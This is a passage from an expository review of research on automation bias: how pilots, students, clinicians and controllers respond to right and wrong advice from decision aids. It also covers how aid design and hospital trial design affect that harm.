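| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid was silent about | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid raised overall accuracy by five percentage points, but it also made students far more likely to miss events it did not report. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six of its wrong instructions. The aid did not make the work feel easier or free enough attention for students to track the target better.

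Skitka's NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, but they missed 2.44 of the six on average, which means they noticed only 59%. The 65% is probably a slip, since it is also the share of wrong instructions they followed (3.92 of six). Aviation Today, summarising the published paper, reports that students missed 41% of events with the aid and 3% without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. All three figures match the averages in the table.

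*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) states in its abstract that the students without an aid outperformed those with one. This is true for the events the aid did not flag, but false for the session as a whole. People who know the experiment only from its abstract could easily conclude that the aid was a mistake.

### How often an aid can fail and still be worth having

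The same data show roughly how unreliable this aid could become before the students would be better off without it. When the aid worked, it added 11.18 correct responses over 88 events, or 0.127 per event. When it was silent, it cost 2.26 responses over six events, or 0.377 per event. Call the gain g and the loss L, let f be the share of events on which the aid fails, and let w be how much such an event matters compared with an ordinary one. The aid breaks even when

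(1 − f) × g = f × w × L

which gives

f = g/(g + wL)

If all events matter equally, w is 1 and the break-even failure rate is 0.127/0.504, or about 25%. If an event the aid misses matters ten times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even rate is 0.127/3.9, or about 3%.

Wrong instructions did more harm than no instructions. The unaided students' total implies that they got almost full marks on those six events, so the loss was about 0.65 per event. That loss gives a break-even rate of 16% with equal weights and 2% with the tenfold weight.

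In the experiment, the aid failed on 12 of every 100 events. With it, the students gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the other 88 events and about 6.2 fewer on those 12. The aid was therefore worth having only if the events it failed on mattered less than 1.8 times as much as ordinary ones. In a cockpit or a control room, the events that an aid misses could easily matter more than that.

These percentages are rough, partly because the researchers scored the two kinds of event differently. A student had to press the right button on the 88 ordinary events, but pressing any button counted as noticing one of the six silent events. Unaided students got about 82% of the ordinary events right and noticed 97% of the silent ones, and much of that gap may come from the easier scoring. Stricter scoring would probably have made the aid's silence look less harmful and raised the 25% figure.

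The formula also assumes that people rely on the aid equally however often it fails, which is almost certainly false. Students who thought that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more. If an aid failed so rarely that people stopped checking, L would rise to nearly 1, and the break-even rate would fall to about 12% with equal weights and just over 1% with the tenfold weight. A very reliable aid's failure rate may still be well below the break-even rate, but each failure would do more damage than the failures in this experiment.

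### Not looking, or not believing

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues wrote in 1998 that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Using cues this way fits Gigerenzer's sense of "heuristic", but it differs from take-the-best, which starts with the most valid cue. In Skitka's simulator the most valid cues were the gauges and the map, and students who relied on the aid started with the most convenient cue instead.

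Other researchers think that people trust the machine too much, because of its reputation or because it has served them well. Aviation Today adds that people may treat the computer as an authority, or as a teammate, in which case they put in less effort, as members of a group often do. These explanations lead to different predictions when the contradictory evidence is in plain view. Someone who was only avoiding the effort of looking should now use the evidence, while someone who considers the computer a better authority should discount it.

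Skitka tested this with three written scenarios. In the first, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying an aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied each source's reliability and the distance to the nearest airport. Choosing to follow the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. In similar scenarios, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and 61 decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor.

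The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so the students had no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, when one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not look for other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. She found this encouraging because getting people to look should be easier than changing how they weigh what they see.

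However, an average near zero can hide opposite preferences. In the aircraft scenario, students tended to fall into two groups, one leaning moderately towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards whichever source indicated a shutdown, whether it was the computer (0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). They seem to have preferred acting to doing nothing, especially when inaction could release radioactivity. Some commission errors in the simulator may have the same cause, because following a wrong instruction usually meant pressing something.

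The scenarios were also easy. Students read each source's reliability as a percentage, had nothing else to attend to, and could see that the sensible answer was to pick the source with the higher percentage. The results are good evidence that people do not always discount information that contradicts a computer, but much weaker evidence about how a pilot would respond in a noisy cockpit.

Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings people opened in a simulated life-support system. In their study, 18 engineering students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 followed it even though they had opened all of them and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that did not fit, whereas those who missed it spent no extra time on them. Manzey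 and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, because the students still opened the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they showed.

In a second experiment, they stopped the simulation once each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. From the answers they identified three routes to a commission error: checking too little, checking without taking anything in, and knowingly discounting the contradiction. So discounting does happen, although Skitka's students showed no general tendency towards it. The second route is particularly awkward for evaluators because a hospital's computer records may show that a doctor opened the laboratory results before accepting a diagnosis, but not that the doctor took them in.

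Being busy is probably only part of the explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. They also argue that the different ways of falling into this bias differ morally. Someone who never looks at the evidence is closer to being negligent, while someone who sees it and still defers to the machine has given up their own judgement. The 11 students who looked at the evidence but didn't take it in are hard to place in either group.

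### A second person, a warning and a reminder

Adding a second person did not reduce missed events when Skitka had 144 students work on the flight simulator either alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report, or 31%. If two people watching independently each missed 31% of events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31).

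Skitka's co-pilots may have been too busy to help, because they also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Each member of a pair may also have relied on the other to keep watch. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a drop from 31% to 10%, but it could have missed a small benefit. Skitka reports that pilots working in pairs in a related NASA study also showed automation bias.

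The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who were told they could check the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only the last group followed reliably fewer than the others. None of the training reduced omission errors.

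Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. This made no difference, perhaps because a reminder that never changes doesn't show which instructions to doubt. Other changes to how an aid presents its advice have worked better.

Seeing an aid fail seems to make people more careful. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who were shown the aid making a mistake at the start of a two-hour session went on to check 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no mistake. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid kept working but stayed below the other group's. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, likewise concludes that exposing people to failures in training works better than warning them, although it does not eliminate the bias. Stein also cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer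 errors of both kinds, while merely having a procedure to follow did not have the same effect.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medicine has produced the largest body of controlled research on decision aids that are sometimes wrong. In one early experiment, residents read electrocardiograms alongside computer interpretations that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Stein reports that the residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

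In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a much larger trial, in which hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Advice from an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when the model also explained its answer. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, but the difference between those two figures was too small to be reliable. For advice without explanations, the break-even formula gives 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or 20%. If more than about a fifth of the advice had come from the biased model, these clinicians would have done better without any. This is close to the result for students pressing buttons, but the tasks are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence.

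Jabbour's trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how much AI can help, because current models are far better and can give useful advice on harder cases. In a newer trial that Stein describes, advice from the language model GPT-4 raised accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. Those gains are several times as large as Jabbour's. The harm from wrong advice depends more on how people respond to the advice, so there is less reason to expect that harm to have shrunk.

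In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice was correct throughout. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases where they appeared, they lowered scores on those cases by about 24 percentage points. But every doctor received advice, so the trial does not show whether those given errors did worse than they would have without it.

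Another way to measure harm is to record a clinician's answer before and after the advice. Stein reports that in 6–11% of cases clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they changed an incorrect answer to a correct one. The figure also leaves out clinicians who see the advice first and so never form an opinion of their own.

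### Testing the person and the aid together

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, set out to measure how people respond to advice across the full range from good to bad. In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They saw some cases with no AI, some with a predicted chance of an emergency, some with notes highlighting relevant data, and some with both. A good rater is very concerned about patients heading for an emergency and not very concerned about the rest.

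*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers' summary of the results, reports that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. A decline of more than 100% makes sense if performance means the gap in concern between emergency patients and the others. If people without AI rate emergency patients 3 points higher, a 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline turns it into −0.6, so that people worry more about the patients who are not in danger.

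The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases too. Morey and colleagues think that participants could not reliably tell a right prediction from a wrong one, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patient. They do not think that participants were lazy or had deliberately handed over the decision. Their explanation fits Manzey's students who looked without seeing better than it fits Skitka's idea that people fail to look. The notes did little to help when a prediction accompanied them. Mike Rayo, quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), said that the prediction "swept everything else away".

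Morey and colleagues draw three conclusions about testing. First, developers should test an aid together with the people who will use it, because testing the algorithm alone does not show how it will change their decisions. Second, they should include difficult cases on which the aid performs well, moderately and badly, and report each group separately, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Third, because no test finds every failure, they should aim to help people notice and recover from failures nobody foresaw, rather than count on fixing each one as they find it. The researchers admit that such testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

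Reporting the results separately also lets a hospital adjust them to its own mix of cases. Suppose a test finds that an aid raises accuracy by 10 points when it does well, makes no difference when it does moderately, and lowers accuracy by 30 points when it does badly. In a hospital where these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of cases, the aid raises accuracy by 6.5 points (8 − 1.5). Where they make up 50%, 25% and 25%, it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points (5 − 7.5). A single average would reflect whatever mix of cases the researchers chose.

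The second hospital could discover its problem only by separately measuring how often the aid did badly on its own patients, because ten selected cases are far too few to estimate this.

### Doing better together than either alone

Complementarity, in which the person and the aid together outperform either one alone, is hard to achieve. Acting alone, Skitka's aid would have responded correctly to 88 of 100 events. Students with the aid averaged 88.67. They responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events the aid got wrong but made errors on 5 of the other 88, so their supervision added almost nothing.

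A person can improve on a more accurate aid only by choosing well when to overrule it. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, with the aid right in 18 and the doctor in eight. If the doctor always gives way, the pair gets 90 cases right. If the doctor gives way in a random half of the disagreements, the pair gets 85. To do better than 90, the doctor has to be more than 2.25 times (18/8) as likely to overrule the aid when it is wrong as when it is right, which Morey's participants would have found very difficult.

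Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The losses came mainly from decision tasks. The combination tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

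The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were more accurate, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when advice about it is wrong, whereas those who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong moments. The arithmetic of the previous example does not explain the difference, because it works the same way whether the aid or the doctor is better.

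Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few used language models like today's. As AI becomes more accurate than people at more tasks, more decisions will fall into the group where people and AI together did worse than AI alone. Better AI could therefore make complementarity rarer even while it makes people's decisions more accurate.

How much this matters depends on whether the aid could work alone. If a hospital is deciding whether to give its doctors an aid, the relevant figure is the gain of 0.64. Complementarity is the right test when the aid could replace the doctor, or when the doctor is supposed to guard against its mistakes.

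### Do students and planted errors exaggerate the problem?

Many of these experiments used students, who had little training and nothing at stake. Stein notes that systematic reviews find experts less prone to automation bias than novices, but not immune. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still made even the most experienced radiologists much less accurate.

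Experience does not protect against every kind of error. Jovchevski and colleagues mention that more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more likely to make omission errors. Morey's study cannot show how much experience helps, because only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses.

Pilots have also done worse with a wrong aid than with none. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to work out whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail and respond accordingly. Pilots made many more correct decisions with accurate advice than with no advice, but fewer with inaccurate advice, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as naming the problem.

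There is much less evidence on reactor operators, and some of it points the other way. Laboratory studies often find that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off among operators in a realistic reactor simulator and did not find it. Operators work in trained crews and know their plant well, which may protect them. But studies of operators are usually small, because few are available, so they can miss a real effect. Skitka's reactor scenario did not test operators, since its "shift supervisors" were students reading a story.

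Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure, but real aids may fail much less often. A higher failure rate in the experiment exaggerates the total harm, though anyone who knows the real rate can correct for this with the break-even formula. It does not necessarily exaggerate the harm from each failure. Manzey's students checked less when they had seen no failures, so people whose aid almost never fails may be less prepared for a mistake than people in an experiment with many errors.

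Planted errors may differ from the errors that aids make in practice. Researchers usually arrange for other evidence to contradict the aid clearly, so they can be certain when someone should have overruled it. Real aids may fail mostly on ambiguous cases, where following the aid does little harm because an unaided person might also get them wrong. This cannot be true of every aid, since Morey's algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy. For an aid already in use, evaluators can build the test from mistakes it has actually made.

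## Experiments on the form and timing of advice

Two aids with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm, depending on what they show and when. An aid that quickly suggests a single workable action may be best if experts mostly work by recognition, but one that makes them think may be better if they mainly need to catch mistakes. Researchers have tested both ideas, most often with pilots, by giving similar groups the same problem with differently designed aids.

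### Suggesting a route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots replan four flights around bad weather with a computer program. Ten pilots used each of its three versions. In the simplest version, pilots sketched a route on a map and the program worked out fuel and arrival time. Another version would also find a route if the pilot asked for one and set limits on rain and turbulence. The most automated version proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared.

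On the first flight, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer flew the one it proposed. Only two of the ten who sketched their own chose that route, and six passed further north of the storm. Layton and colleagues think sketching made these pilots more cautious. To draw the route one leg at a time, they had to zoom in on the point where it turned south, which showed them how close the next leg came to the storm. Several then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the 20 other pilots looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable on this flight.

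The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to expose a weakness in the program, which treated forecasts as certain. The program automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might have merged, although a western route was clearly better.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
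| Computer route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference in route choice is weak evidence, because a gap as wide as one against four would appear about 30% of the time if the versions were equally good. The right-hand column is more surprising. Pilots who got the automatic suggestion explored more alternatives than anyone else, so they were not simply accepting it. Several worked out the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the suggestion without examining its risks as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

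The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) concludes from both groups that an early suggestion can change how people understand the situation as well as how they compare solutions. This is a problem for any design that relies on a person to catch the computer's mistakes, because the person's view of the situation may no longer be independent.

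Pilots also chose poor routes when they worked without suggestions. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south of a storm and into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. All ten pilots with the automatic suggestion went north. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot sketched a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route. The one sketcher who chose the poor eastern route found it without help, by picking the best-looking next point each time and never comparing whole routes.

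Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. Pilots would benefit from a fast search but would still have to look at the weather to decide. The researchers acknowledged that pilots might overlook a better route that the computer had not shown.

### Showing the state or commanding an action

An aid can describe a problem and leave the response to the pilot, or it can recommend a response. The choice matters a great deal when ice builds up on an aircraft. If the ice makes the wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose, but the usual recovery from a tail stall is to pull back. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

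*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment in detail. The experiment compared a status display, which showed where the ice was, with a command display, which showed what to do. The 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, with one of the displays or neither. Sixteen of the approaches involved ice on the wing or the tail, and the displays were right 70% of the time. Pilots without a display stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with either display stalled 18% of the time when the information was accurate and 89% of the time when it was not.

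Accurate information therefore prevented about 12 stalls per 100 encounters, and inaccurate information caused about 59. By the break-even formula used for Skitka's students, such an aid would reduce stalls only if its error rate were below 12/(12 + 59), or about 17%. At the experiment's 30% error rate, pilots with a display would stall in about 39% of encounters (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots without one.

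Wrong information was especially harmful on the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar, according to the abstract of Sarter and Schroeder's article on the experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Commands probably did more harm because they tell the pilot what to do. A pilot who only sees "ice on the tail" still has to work that out, and may notice in the process that the aircraft does not feel as it should.

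Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are more open to commands, which they think may suit urgent problems even if the pilot sometimes acts wrongly as a result. They think status displays may suit cases that allow more time or where a wrong action would be very serious.

The second view seems more useful, because no aid is perfectly reliable and some commands are worth having. TCAS gives a command when a collision may be less than half a minute away. If crews could see only the other aircraft's position, they would have to choose a manoeuvre in seconds, and both crews might choose the same one. But Bragg's rule does not settle the case that Sarter and Schroeder tested, because a stall close to the ground is urgent and a wrong response can be fatal.

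Computerised procedures in reactor control rooms combine the two approaches, since the screen shows the next step along with relevant plant data. O'Hara and colleagues found that operators were faster and more accurate with these procedures than with paper ones. Paper procedures also prescribe each step, so the comparison does not show the effect of giving operators commands. The main change is that software now does some of the checking that operators used to do by reading instruments. Some of the crews that Roth and colleagues filmed caught their own mistake when a step did not fit the state of the plant. Researchers could test whether crews would still do so with computerised procedures by having the software wrongly mark a step as satisfied and seeing who notices.

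### Letting the person answer first

A critiquing system lets the person do the work and objects only when it detects a possible mistake. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested one with medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood, which can cause bad reactions to transfusions. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red blood cells whose markers are known, and sees which samples react. If a sample carries a marker but does not react, the technologist can usually rule out the antibody to that marker. Technologists can easily rule out the wrong antibody or stop before ruling out enough.

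Technologists who used the critiquing system misdiagnosed fewer of the four test cases than a group without it, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.000005). This is good evidence that criticism can help trained people. Because the comparison group had no aid, the result does not show that criticism works better than giving the technologist the answer.

Criticism lets the person form an opinion before the computer can influence it, and it takes little time when the person makes no mistakes. However, a critic can be silent either because the work is correct or because the software cannot detect the error. People who learn to treat silence as approval could miss problems, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce.

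Other designs make everyone stop and think, whether or not they have made a mistake. The best-known test is Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which about 200 people recruited online chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait for the advice, or click to see it. These obstacles, known as cognitive forcing, made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but some still did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this mistake most, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

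The participants were not experts and had nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how a doctor would respond. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022) is closer to clinical work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI tool, and some had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make them slower.

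Answering first seems to have made the radiologists more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That helps if the aid is often wrong, but hurts if the aid is usually right and the radiologist is not. Their reluctance to consult a colleague is also worrying, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it when they should be checking it.

### Starting before the emergency

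Making people answer first also leaves them without help while they work out the answer. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by supporting pilots throughout the flight. A pilot who cannot reach the planned destination has to choose another airport, and careful pilots keep an alternative in mind even when nothing is wrong. The researchers wanted to see whether an aid could help with that preparation, so that pilots would reason forward from the situation rather than backward from a recommendation.

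Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines flew three scenarios in a simulated Airbus A320. All had a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runways and fuel remaining on arrival. Eight had only the table, and only after the emergency began. Another eight also got up to three recommended airports at that point. A third group of eight had "continuous support", with the table visible throughout the flight and possible problems highlighted in yellow or red, but no recommendations. The last eight had continuous support followed by recommendations in the emergency.

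In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and has good ground connections. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the aid did not account for traffic. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic. In another scenario, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva, and almost everyone chose the same sensible airport, so the main difference was how long they took.

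| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after engine failure, compared with table only |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations clearly made pilots more likely to overlook traffic than the table alone did. Eight pilots per group were too few to show which of the three kinds of AI support was safest, and the time differences between them were also too small to be reliable. The researchers had expected continuous support to be slower than recommendations, but it was not.

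A third scenario suggests why. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest suitable airport. Pilots who had continuous support followed by recommendations decided an average of 82 seconds sooner than those who had only recommendations, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with continuous support had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who first saw Casablanca in the recommendation had to check it before accepting it.

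This is probably the most promising way to reconcile speed with deliberation, because the pilots did their thinking when they had time. It works only if they prepare for the right problem. During the several minutes they spent securing the engine after it failed, the aircraft moved and their plans became partly out of date. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing, but once it closed, they needed a convenient airport nearby.

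A display that never recommends anything can also push people towards a particular choice through what it emphasises. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet, which the aid marked in red. Pilots with only the table barely mentioned the wet runway, while several of those who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway perfectly safe.

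In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the highlights in principle. Some pilots suggested that the aid should hold back its recommendation until they had reached their own decision. One compared this to a captain who avoids naming an airport first, because the first officer would probably just agree. Forced delays are often unpopular, but at least some pilots would welcome one that resembles how they already work with each other.

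### Advice that matches the expert's own strategy

An aid could also fit experts' thinking by suggesting what they would have done anyway. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this with 16 air traffic controllers in *Strategic Conformance* (2016). The controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator without help. Later they saw the same conflicts, disguised so that they would not recognise them, with advice that appeared to come from a computer. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but workable one.

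Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, so matching an expert's strategy seems to save time and make advice more acceptable. However, they also rejected some of their own solutions. They may distrust advice they think comes from a machine, or they may not solve the same problem the same way twice. The second explanation would fit Goldberg's finding that clinical psychologists were inconsistent from case to case. Either way, designers cannot expect experts to accept all advice, even when it copies them closely.

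Acceptance is not a good measure of an aid's value either, because an aid that perfectly copied a controller would repeat the controller's mistakes and probably make the controller feel more certain about them. Copying is more useful for matters of style than for decisions that affect safety. For example, if two solutions are equally safe and a controller always prefers to turn the faster aircraft, the aid may as well suggest the solution that does so.

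### Giving clinicians something to think about

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how individual pieces of AI information affect doctors' thinking. They had 25 doctors in advanced training for intensive care think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, all chosen because their cases were complicated. The options were fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, and diuretics, which remove excess fluid. For three of the four patients, each doctor saw AI information drawn from the records of similar patients. Depending on the display, this information might include the patient's unusual features, the risk of death, what other doctors had done, or a recommended treatment.

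Mentioning a treatment could be enough to make doctors consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 gave them. One doctor acknowledged that, without that mention, the idea might not have come up unless the patient's breathing got worse.

Seeing a patient's unusual features also made doctors think harder. One display highlighted a patient's history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more evidence, decided the old problem had resolved, and concluded she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The researchers saw no effect from showing doctors how a patient was typical. These results fit the studies of nurses and reactor crews, in which people began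 to deliberate when something did not make sense.

Doctors usually followed advice that agreed with their own assessment and rejected advice that did not. When they rejected it, some thought of a better argument for their own plan and one thought of a new possible diagnosis, so a wrong suggestion can occasionally improve a doctor's reasoning. Doctors also changed their minds when they learned that few others had chosen a treatment. This is a weaker reason, because the others may have been treating healthier patients or may have been wrong.

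The same problem affects the predicted risks. If patients who received diuretics survived more often, this may be because doctors gave diuretics to patients who were already recovering. Some doctors still used these figures to choose between treatments. The study shows that the information changed their reasoning. It could not show whether their decisions improved, because nobody knew which treatment was best for these patients. The group that saw each display was also very small.

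In observations of six intensive care teams and in interviews, clinicians wanted different things from AI for different decisions. When guidelines prescribe what to do, such as starting antibiotics quickly, they mainly wanted confirmation. They were more interested in being challenged on difficult questions, such as what they might have overlooked in a patient who is not improving. One wanted something to "short-circuit" habitual thinking in such cases. But doctors who tried the displays often wanted to form their own impression first, which suggests that the same information could distract them at the start of a case and be useful later.

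### When a pause is worth the time

A pause helps when it leads people to catch wrong advice. It does harm when it leads them to reject right advice, or when the delay itself is costly. Let f be the share of advice that is wrong, s the share of wrong advice that people catch only because of the pause, and L the harm avoided each time. Let r be the share of right advice that they reject because of the pause, G the benefit lost each time, and d the average cost of the delay. The pause is worthwhile when

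f × s × L > (1 − f) × r × G + d

Suppose that 10% of advice is wrong, the pause helps people catch half of it, and each catch prevents 100 units of harm. The pause then prevents 5 units of harm per case. If it also makes people reject 5% of the right advice, and each rejection causes 20 units of harm, it adds 0.9 units per case. The pause is worthwhile as long as the delay itself causes less than 4.1 units of harm per case. If only 2% of advice is wrong, the pause prevents 1 unit and adds 0.98, so it is worthwhile only if the delay causes less than 0.02 units.

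These numbers are invented, but they show why forced deliberation suits some aids better than others. A pilot has about five seconds to respond to "Climb, climb", so a short pause could be disastrous. A doctor adjusting a stable patient's treatment can usually spare a minute. Reactor crews often have time to discuss what is wrong, but some of their actions are urgent, so a pause that is sensible at one step of a procedure could be dangerous at the next.

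The calculation also suggests that requiring a pause in every case will become harder to justify as aids improve. A designer could instead require one only where the advice is most doubtful. If 2% of all advice is wrong but half of the errors fall in a tenth of the cases, 10% of the advice in those cases is wrong, and a pause there is as valuable as in the original example. People would also be interrupted a tenth as often, which should make them less inclined to resent the pauses or click through them. However, the doubtful cases are hard to identify. An aid's confidence score is the obvious guide, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, models can be wrong with high confidence, and those errors would get no pause.

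## Trials and monitoring of decision aids in hospitals

Experiments with written or past cases show how people respond to advice, but they don't show whether patients do better once a hospital starts using a decision aid. Hospitals can test this directly because serious events are common enough to count. If 1% of hospital stays end in death, a trial with 60,000 stays will include about 600 deaths. No airline could compare collision rates with and without TCAS in this way, because collisions are too rare.

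### What to randomise

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the decision aid at random, so the groups with and without it should otherwise differ only by chance. They can randomise patients, clinicians or whole wards.

Randomising patients gives the most similar groups, but the same doctor treats some patients with the aid and others without it. A doctor who learns from the aid will probably treat both groups better, so the trial underestimates the benefit. This may have happened with the Michigan residents, whose decisions about chest pain were as good in the weeks without probability cards as in the weeks with them.

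Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, although colleagues still talk to each other. A trial may also have only a few dozen clinicians, and the best ones may land in the same group by chance. Randomising wards keeps whole teams together, which suits an aid that everyone on the ward can see. The drawback is that patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so each additional patient adds less information:

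effective number of patients = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of patients, m the number per ward, and ρ the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 60,893 hospital stays on 74 wards, m is about 823. The trial then gives as much statistical information as about 33,400 independent patients if ρ is 0.001, but only as much as about 6,600 if ρ is 0.01.

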